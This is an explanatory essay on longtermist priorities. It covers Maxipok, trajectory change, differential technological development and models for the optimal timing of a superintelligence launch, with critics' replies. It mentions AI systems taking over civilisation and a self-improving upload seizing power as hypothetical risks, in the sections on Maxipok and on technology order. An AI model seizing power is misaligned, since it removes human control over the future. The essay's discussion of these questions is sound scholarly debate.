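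Schwitzgebel raised a different worry about the far future, which is that nobody can tell whether an action will do good or harm. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Longtermists often reply that existential risks are an exception, since people can identify a danger today, reduce it, and be fairly confident that survival is good. Thorstad answers that if experts overlooked three factors that change the value of survival by many orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others.

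Doubt of this kind is a reason to study the options before spending heavily on them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no direct action worked today, society could pay for research or save money until something did. The argument would fail completely only if it were nearly certain that no useful action will ever be found. This is a fair point, but it supports patience more than urgency, and saving is little use to people who expect the transition within a few years.

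### Why safety is undersupplied

A country that reduces existential risk pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the world. Bostrom adds that even a world government would receive only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to later generations. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the 8 billion people alive now make up less than a millionth of those who would gain. Future people might gladly pay us to be careful, but they have no way to do so.

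This explains why governments might do less than they should, but not why they do so little. Suppose a programme would reduce extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point. In a country of 340 million people, that would save 340,000 citizens in expectation. At $1 million a life, the country should be willing to pay $340 billion by itself, even if it gave no weight to foreigners or future generations. If it refuses, the more likely reasons are short election cycles, difficulty imagining the danger, or doubt, which may be justified, that the programme would work.

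Neglect of safety also makes it harder to argue that risk will fall. Each generation is tempted to leave safety to somebody else, and the living cannot punish their successors for doing so. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk, the next 100,000 would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million. The argument for priority therefore depends on people undersupplying safety today but supplying it almost perfectly in every later generation. Something about the transition would have to change their incentives or take the decision away from them.

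Neglect also does not show how much anyone should spend. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support from an expansive kind, which would call for very large investments and needs further argument. The first few billion dollars may do a great deal of good even if the next trillion would do much less.

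### If only people alive now count

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can ignore the dispute about whether risk will fall, because it concerns later centuries. They still have a reason to prevent an early catastrophe, because it would kill them and everyone they know. *High risk, low reward* allows that some projects may be worth their cost for this reason alone.

Estimates of risk and cost determine which projects these are. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, spending on AI safety would save one of the 8 billion people now alive for every $12,500, about three times the price of saving a life with bed nets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the same spending removes the same share of the risk, the price falls to $250. Here, unlike in the simple model, a higher risk makes the work more valuable. Pandemic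 preparation would be far too expensive if it only prevented extinction, but Bostrom noted in 2002 that the same measures help to contain ordinary epidemics, which may well justify them.

For someone who counts only harm to people alive now, most of the difference between an existential catastrophe and a merely terrible one disappears. With 8 billion people alive, Parfit's first war kills 7.92 billion and his second kills 80 million more, so the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first to the second. A refuge that saved the last few thousand people would have very little value, and permanent stagnation would matter only as far as it made present lives shorter or worse. Someone with this view might even want to hurry the transition, since a cure for ageing would be worth more to them than to anyone who can wait.

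People alive today also care about things that will outlast them. Parents hope to have grandchildren, and scientists and builders often work on projects they won't live to finish. Extinction would defeat those hopes even if unborn people had no claim on us. This concern extends a few generations ahead, and perhaps further, but it doesn't grow with the number of stars someone might settle.

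## Whether avoiding catastrophe should be the only aim

People who give the transition priority still have to decide what to aim for. In 2002 Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule treats all okay outcomes alike. If only a loss of at least 90 per cent of the future's potential value counts as existential, a future with 15 per cent of that value is okay, and Maxipok gives no reason to improve it.

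Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely. Bostrom's example is a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so under maximin we should do whatever would be best if the world were about to end, which presumably means enjoying the time left. Maxipok avoids this because it depends on how likely the disaster is.

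Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", since people have other moral aims besides preventing global disaster. He hoped it would correct a bias towards projects that make donors feel good. Existential risks are not yet hurting anyone, so people who work on them get little of that feeling. He made a stronger claim in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), but only about total utilitarians who are neutral about risk. As *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, he argued that they should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". In a 2013 reply to Nick Beckstead, he added that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, with few plausible futures in between.

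If many possible futures lie between existential catastrophe and the best outcomes, trajectory change becomes a rival aim. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* defines this as improving the long-term future other than by preventing existential catastrophe, and adds that the improvement must be "sticky" to affect the long term.

### When Maxipok gives the wrong answer

MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that even people who care most about the far future should not follow Maxipok. They separate two ways in which an action can help. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Let *x* be the action and *b* a baseline in which the same time or money goes to waste. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of the future is *P* times *K*, and the action gains

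*PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)*

The term (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The term *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*) is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

In their example, *Strong World Government*, advanced bioweapons have made small terrorist groups able to kill everyone on Earth. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten official control over citizens, which would make civilisation 5 per cent worse at every later time. With the value of the future set at 1 if nothing changes, the gain is

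*(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04*

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

The result depends on the numbers. The government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent, or if the 1 per cent risk came back every century for at least six centuries, since the chance of surviving all six is only about 94 per cent. Even under Maxipok, the government would be the wrong choice if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The example still shows that a rule that ignores every loss short of catastrophe can recommend giving up too much for safety.

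Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calls the same two quantities Surviving and Flourishing, and uses them to compare whole areas of work. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future it then gets will on average be a tenth as good as it could be, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, whereas making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and they do not show that anyone knows how to make the future better. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* judges Flourishing to be the larger and more neglected problem but probably the harder to make progress on, and concludes that the two deserve priority "in the same ballpark".

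### The assumption behind Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

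They think the main reason to believe this is an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures form two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with hardly anything in between, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside them. If so, the main thing people can do is make a future in the high-value cluster more likely.

Maxipok also requires differences within each cluster to be small. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as fairly innocuous, but it may be the more demanding assumption. In the world government example, both outcomes that avoid extinction lie in the high cluster, at 1 and 0.95, yet the difference between them still outweighs the reduction in risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion to make okay futures permanently better by one part in 100,000 would be worth about as much as spending it on AI safety.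 So Maxipok holds only if the differences people can make within the high cluster are small compared with the changes they can make to the risk, which are often tiny.

The possibility of a permanent world dictator casts doubt on Dichotomy, because the dictator's preferences might produce a future anywhere between the worst possible and the best. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless think there are interesting arguments for Dichotomy.

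### Convergence on a good society

Bostrom suggested in 2013 that many civilisations, once good enough, would approach the best path over time. A civilisation able to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90 per cent, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough.

There is an economic argument for expecting this. People get less and less from spending more on themselves, but the good they can do for others need not diminish in the same way. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

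*U = ln(x) + y ÷ 1,000*

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* what they spend on doing good. They will spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything beyond that on doing good. Someone with 2,000 units gives away half, and someone with a million gives away 99.9 per cent. In a very rich future, even a weak wish to do good could therefore direct nearly all resources.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires do not fade with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible, or collect star systems as others collect stamps. One person's wish to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but if many people share it, their competition has no limit. People who spend their wealth on moral aims may be mistaken about what is good and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments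 because he suspects they would change his mind.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share their evidence. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows would not, the commenter says, because no facts would settle their dispute. The suggestion is reasonable, but the agreement theorems the commenter has in mind assume that people start with the same prior beliefs, and in ethics they plainly don't. Agreement would also not be enough, since everyone might agree on a mistake.

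### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy might also be true if there is a limit to how good a future can be and most surviving civilisations would get close to it. One such view adds up everyone's wellbeing, *v*, and then applies a function *f* that always rises but levels off:

*V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)*

The common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people might then be nearly as good as anything could be. This fits many people's intuitions and explains why nobody should give up everything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

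However, the limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but not so low that the world is already near it, because then survival would add little. The view also implies that what we should do today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or how many aliens there are, since these affect how close the total is to the limit. If the universe already contains a great many beings, anything we do changes the total only slightly. A small enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, so someone who believed in the limit would act much like someone who did not.

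Suffering is a further difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in constant agony. A technology might bring this civilisation to a painless end, but would otherwise make the population in agony ten times as large. If that would be ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper says below 10 per cent, which seems to be a slip.) Many people would find the 90 per cent threshold about right, which suggests that badness has no lower limit even if goodness has an upper one.

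In that case bad futures could vary enormously in value, which contradicts Dichotomy. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the common-sense utopia is good, so a chance of that future slightly above one in 10²² would outweigh a certainty of the utopia. Someone who holds this view might therefore prefer extinction to survival, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

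A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred death could end their lives. The exception would be suffering created deliberately to threaten others. But animals cannot make that choice, and a tyrant could deny it to digital minds. On the asymmetric view, the danger would matter unless its probability were extremely close to zero.

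### Uses of resources that far exceed all others

Perhaps the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than nearly anything else a civilisation would do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of that use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made anything else would have a future worth almost nothing compared with the enormously good one it could have had.

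This claim depends on how good the best use of matter is compared with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but MacAskill and Assadi reply that nearly all arrangements also fail to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

Some evidence suggests that experiences differ hugely in value. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. These two ideas are compatible, because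 holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even though holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

We can infer little from this about minds that nobody has built yet. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, and they note that the question gets harder if value includes things like the appreciation of beauty. They argue that even if valorium exists, it gives little support to Dichotomy.

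### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their reason is that different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose one thing, valorium, is 1,000 times as good as anything else, and the groups who want to make it hold 30 per cent of all resources. The future is then about 30 per cent as good as it could be, so it falls in neither cluster. Raising those groups' share to 31 per cent would add about one per cent of the value of the best possible future, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would add only 0.3 per cent. People might influence these shares before anyone settles space, without drastically changing humanity's potential.

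A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that division could support Dichotomy if there are enough groups. With a vast number of them, good and bad outcomes would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value, and nobody could do much to change it. This argument works only if the groups turn out well or badly independently of one another. Settlers who all came from one planet, with similar laws and AI systems, would share many of the same faults. People might also be able to change the average even if it were predictable. If an early rule made each of a million settlements one percentage point more likely to turn out well, the share that did so would rise by about one percentage point.

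*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues from uncertainty about whether societies converge, whether value has a limit and how good the best uses of resources are. If you give some credence to outcomes falling into two clusters and some to outcomes being spread smoothly, your overall distribution puts substantial probability on outcomes in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi notice a gap in this argument. If the best futures are far better in the two-cluster world than in the other, the two-cluster world might dominate the calculation even if it is less likely. Whether the best futures are far better there depends on how one compares value between moral theories. If the distance between the best and worst possible futures is set to be the same under every theory, no theory gets extra weight for assigning very large values. If the badness of stubbing a toe is held fixed instead, a theory on which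 valorium is 1,000 times as good as anything else can outweigh more modest ones. But then a theory on which it is 100,000 times as good may outweigh that one, and so on without end. MacAskill and Assadi think this suggests that the method gives too much weight to extreme views.

Uncertainty weakens Maxipok as a general rule, but it can also favour what Maxipok recommends in a particular case. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that civilisation would eventually recover fully from the strong world government's faults, and a 10 per cent chance that the 5 per cent loss would last. The expected loss is then 0.005, less than the 0.01 gained in safety, so forming the government is the better choice. It becomes the worse choice only if the chance of a lasting loss is above 20 per cent. The case for trajectory change therefore depends heavily on whether such effects last, which is the dispute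 about lock-in and washing out.

If nothing except extinction had lasting effects, that would justify only a narrower rule than Maxipok. The rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, even one built by AI systems that had taken over.

### Replies in defence of the rule

Some replies to *Against Maxipok* accept most of its argument but deny that it refutes Bostrom. One commenter says that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, only more or less useful than other rules. Before giving it up, people would need practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. This defence fits what Bostrom wrote in 2002, but it applies less well to people who have treated existential risk as the only thing that matters. Someone could keep the rule and still check whether a safety measure does large and lasting harm.

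The same commenter proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, according to which most lock-ins that would predictably harm the far future would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. If this is right, most of the disagreement disappears, because the important work on trajectories is also work on existential risk. Nobody has shown that it is right. It is plausible for a dictator with strange tastes but much less so for a flawed constitution or an unfair division of space, which might make the future 5 or 40 per cent worse.

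Another commenter argues that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. Someone who wanted particular values to prevail might have to impose them. This is a strong practical point, but it supports preventing extinction more than it supports Maxipok, because "existential catastrophe" also includes permanent stagnation and badly flawed posthuman futures. Governments would disagree about those for the same reasons they disagree about values.

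A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's newsletter version of the summary, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk either, since people cannot agree whether to slow AI down or keep developing it and try to make it safe. This uncertainty is a problem for both Maxipok and trajectory change, but trajectory change also requires people to judge which futures are better.

*Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier essay, takes a middle position. It roughly accepts that futures fall into clusters, because a great future requires getting many decisions right. If there were 20 such decisions, each with an even chance of going wrong, the chance of getting them all right by luck would be about one in a million. A great future therefore almost certainly needs a process that reliably makes good decisions, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. The essay calls this "good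 reflective governance" and treats it as a second target alongside avoiding catastrophe. Like extinction, it might be self-sustaining, since a society that reasoned well would take care to pass that ability on.

The essay warns against trying to build such a system soon, because nobody yet knows what it would require. A thoughtful dictatorship could also be stable and reflective, yet miss something essential forever. For now, the essay recommends encouraging honesty, cooperation and moral seriousness. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* also recommends giving higher priority to AI tools that help people reason and cooperate.

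### Priorities during the transition

MacAskill and Assadi want to replace the single aim of reducing existential risk with a focus on a broader class of "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Forethought stresses that this makes reducing existential risk no less valuable. Under the broader focus, several questions about the transition matter even if none of the likely answers would lead to catastrophe.

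Under Maxipok, who holds power matters only so far as it affects the chance of catastrophe. On the broader view, it also matters whether the people who design lasting institutions are humble and open to argument. MacAskill and Assadi also want to prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI, which could conflict with limiting how many people control dangerous technology.

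If most future minds are digital, the law on their status could matter more than any other. Suppose 99 per cent of future minds are digital, and a permanent law treating digital minds as property makes their lives half as good as they could have been. The future would lose 49.5 per cent of its value. That is just below the lower of the two thresholds Greaves suggested for an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok would give no reason to oppose the law.

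The allocation of space might be decided early and be very hard to reverse. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources beyond Earth. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a questioner objected that treaties on space have made little progress and that a dominant power could ignore them. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote parts of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, agreed that binding treaties would probably not hold. He thinks space governance is worth studying because advanced AI could make expansion into space possible within decades and governments have other ways to influence it. He does not think space governance should be the next big cause.

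Moorhouse also describes a disagreement about what would count as an improvement. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while others think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes, so both can support Maxipok for a while, but they may want opposite things afterwards. A law that permanently barred AI systems from government would improve the trajectory according to one group and ruin it according to the other.

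Such disagreements are one reason time for reflection is valuable. MacAskill and Assadi propose that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that people should widely debate and explore moral questions, perhaps with help from AI, before making anything permanent. Another participant in the thread compares society to a ship, and would rather improve the ship than steer for a perfect island it will probably never reach. Renewal clauses and open debate fit that approach because people can support them without agreeing on what an ideal society would be. However, renewal clauses protect a society only while its members are still free to refuse renewal.

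## How fast and in what order to proceed

Governments can seldom stop people from inventing something useful, but they may be able to influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. In 2002 Bostrom argued that no ban on a technology with large commercial potential would be completely effective in a world of many independent states. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could wipe out humanity. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

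### Protection before danger

The aim is to shorten the time between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose a weapon would become available in 2040 and a defence in 2045. Bringing the defence forward by three years and delaying the weapon by two closes the gap, even though both still arrive. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to increase research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

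Much research helps both attackers and defenders. Bostrom called such work neutral for security, unless it came from countries "we identify as responsible", because he would welcome their having a lead over possible enemies. Rival countries will each consider themselves responsible, so this exception could turn a safety policy into an arms race. His list of broadly protective technologies has a similar problem because it includes surveillance, which would help governments enforce a ban but could also keep a tyrant in power.

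Somebody also has to enforce the chosen order. Bostrom imagined a case in which a leading laboratory had just built the first general assembler, and destructive replicators were clearly much easier to make than defences. He thought countries should restrict and monitor assemblers until the defences were ready, and pressure any state that refused to join. If persuasion failed, he thought force would be justified, even against a state that had attacked nobody. This follows if catastrophe is otherwise very likely, but governments would be acting on estimates, and a mistaken estimate could lead them to start a war over a danger that didn't exist.

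### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's main example of a desirable order was developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He assumed that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. If it came first and went well, it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences, which would shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

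Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Suppose also that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if people face it alone, but 1 per cent if they have a superintelligence to help. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, if nanotechnology does.

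The argument depends on the risk from superintelligence being the same whenever it arrives. If the extra years allowed researchers to reduce that risk to 1 per cent, both orders would give 89 per cent. So the choice depends on whether extra time would reduce the risk from superintelligence as much as superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology.

Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so developing nanotechnology first might be better if people ought to reach superintelligence by enhancing uploaded humans instead of building artificial minds. An upload would start with a person's values, so nobody would have to write down what it should want, and it would be conscious if the process worked. But human values include ambition and cruelty, and the first upload to improve itself might seize power, as in Bostrom's example of a shriek.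 Research on emulating brains might also teach engineers how to build artificial minds before anyone had copied a whole human one. And if uploads later built an artificial superintelligence, the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

As of late 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler or uploaded a human mind, while AI has advanced very quickly. This is roughly the order Bostrom preferred, though it came about because AI was feasible and profitable, not because anyone adopted his policy. It also weakens one of his reasons for haste, since the world has less need of a superintelligence to defend against assemblers if they are not close behind. Engineered diseases have partly replaced assemblers as a reason for haste, because they could become easier to make before a superintelligence is available to help defend against them. AI systems that fall short of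 superintelligence might make such diseases easier to create, and so lengthen the period of vulnerability.

The actual order of development matters more for uploading. Developers built today's AI systems by training them on data, without scanning a brain. Anyone who still wants uploads first would have to persuade the world to hold AI back until uploading works, which could take decades.

### State risks and transition risks

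How fast to proceed depends on the kind of risk. State risks build up the longer we stay in a dangerous condition, so the natural response is to leave it quickly. Transition risks come from the change itself. If the main danger of superintelligence is that its builders will get its goals wrong, the risk depends on how well they have prepared, and extra years help if people use them well.

The two can be weighed against each other. Let *p* be the risk of a catastrophe if superintelligence is launched now, *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *h* the yearly risk from everything else. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and who thinks a successful launch would end the other dangers, waiting pays until

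*r × p = h × (1 − p)*

The left side is how much waiting slightly longer reduces the transition risk, and the right side is how much state risk the wait adds, counting only the cases in which the launch would have succeeded.

Ord's figures put the risk from dangers other than AI at about 6.7 per cent a century, or roughly 0.07 per cent a year. If launching advanced AI today carries a 10 per cent risk, and research cuts that risk by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is about 39 years from now, when the risk has fallen to 1.3 per cent. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the best delay would be much shorter. Research would have to keep up its pace throughout the delay, and researchers might learn less about how to make AI safe if no one was building more powerful systems.

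### The cost of delay

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many possible lives are lost while space settlement is delayed and starlight goes unused. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion biological humans could live around each. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than 10¹³ possible lives, and far more if minds could run on computers.

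Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

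That comparison counts only the wasted starlight and leaves out the state risk that people would run while they waited. At 0.07 per cent a year, the other dangers would cancel a gain of one percentage point in under fifteen years. A very long delay is therefore worthwhile only if people can first make the waiting period safe. Like the rest of the case for priority, the comparison also depends on a safe future afterwards.

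People mainly concerned for those already alive will judge delay very differently. If what matters is that people alive today live to join a posthuman world, even the eighty-year delay that Bostrom considered in 2002 would be an existential disaster, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point could not justify a delay of ten million years. In 2003 he concluded that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

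### A model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate that balance. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die each day, so never building it isn't safe for them. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, not those of future generations, and leaves out questions about aliens, simulations and the moral status of digital minds.

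In the simplest version, people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch either succeeds or kills everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

*1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%*

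More generally, let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* the quality of life before and after. The threshold is

*1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life and left its quality unchanged, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Better medicine without superintelligence would also lower the threshold, to about 86 per cent for people who could expect 200 years anyway.

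A high threshold doesn't mean that people should launch immediately, because waiting may make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year brings the risk down by two percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is also a loss of two percentage points. At about this level of risk, further waiting stops paying. (The exact formula puts it at about 19 per cent.)

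Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and progress. He also repeats the exercise with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so that later years of life count for less:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 50%, no discounting | Starting risk 50%, discounting | Starting risk 80%, no discounting | Starting risk 80%, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Never launch |
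| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress gives people little reason to wait and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays are under ten years unless the starting risk is very high.

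The 97 per cent threshold for launching now instead of never is much less robust than this pattern. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life and an expected 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44 per cent. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that improvement soon.

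Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, using a curve from studies of health choices. He finds that this change lengthens the best delays only moderately. But on that curve, without discounting, a person would accept the toss if winning multiplied their remaining life by slightly more than two and a half, so the model does not fit someone who would refuse at any multiple.

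The best launch date also depends on how long the person choosing expects to live. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then in the model without discounting the best launch date is about four months away for someone who expects to live another ten years, and fourteen years away for someone who expects to live another seventy. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because they include many people who are old or ill and cannot wait.

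### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

The more elaborate versions separate the time before a full AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, after which progress slows. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months.

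He concludes from results like these that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before deployment. How long they pause would depend on safety tests. If a system keeps passing, its builders can launch early, and if it keeps failing, they should go on working. The tests he models are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

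The scenario also shows how moving faster can increase risk. After the 16-month pause, the risk of killing everyone is still about 20 per cent. If the builders could skip the five-year wait for AGI, their best choice under the model would be to skip it, pause for the same 16 months and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. Adding six percentage points of extinction risk to save five years makes sense for people who want to avoid five years of ordinary deaths, but it would be an extremely bad choice for anyone who accepts the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste".

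In the earlier example of a 10 per cent risk that falls by a twentieth each year, someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait 39 years, whereas the best choice in the basic model for existing people is to launch today.

### Objections from Häggström and others

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He accepts that a well-designed superintelligence could greatly extend life, but objects to leaving out future generations, whom he and many others care about. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this as a way to deny responsibility for a conclusion readers will draw anyway, and fears AI executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify going faster.

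Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model counts only how long and how well people live, when people want other things too. He expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

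Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks an exclusive focus on existing people could be one part of a sounder view, and so is worth examining separately, but he does not endorse it as the correct view. On the surgery comparison, he said that a patient normally makes the final decision and can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. The comparison fails here, because a patient can avoid the risks of surgery by refusing it, while someone who refuses the launch of a superintelligence faces the same risk as those who wanted it.

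Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore approves of killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, just as it approves of taking a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody. Almost everyone would find the first plan monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer it to the second, because the survivors could have descendants.

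Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points are reasonable, although "allowing technology to advance" understates what the people who start the machine would be doing. The model includes none of these distinctions, so it cannot show whether a launch would be permissible. The more elaborate versions face the same objection, since they often imply that we should launch at risks of 20 per cent or more.

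### Children and the human future

Bostrom does consider people's love for one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This argument covers only concern for people who are already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after they die. When a reader raised this, Bostrom agreed that it mattered but said it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had left for possible later work.

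Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strong this wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to how little politicians do for the distant future. But people can care more about their parents' health than about the year 3000 and still think the end of humanity would be terrible. Even modest concern makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the model's best launch date is about nine years away, when the risk is 32 per cent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait nearly 22 years and launch when the risk is 16 per cent.

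Applying the same reasoning to the past gives an uncomfortable result. Suppose that people in 1400 had known of an experiment with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 per cent chance of killing them all. The experiment would have raised their life expectancy to 70 years, so under the simple model they should have gone ahead, even though most likely nobody born since would have existed.

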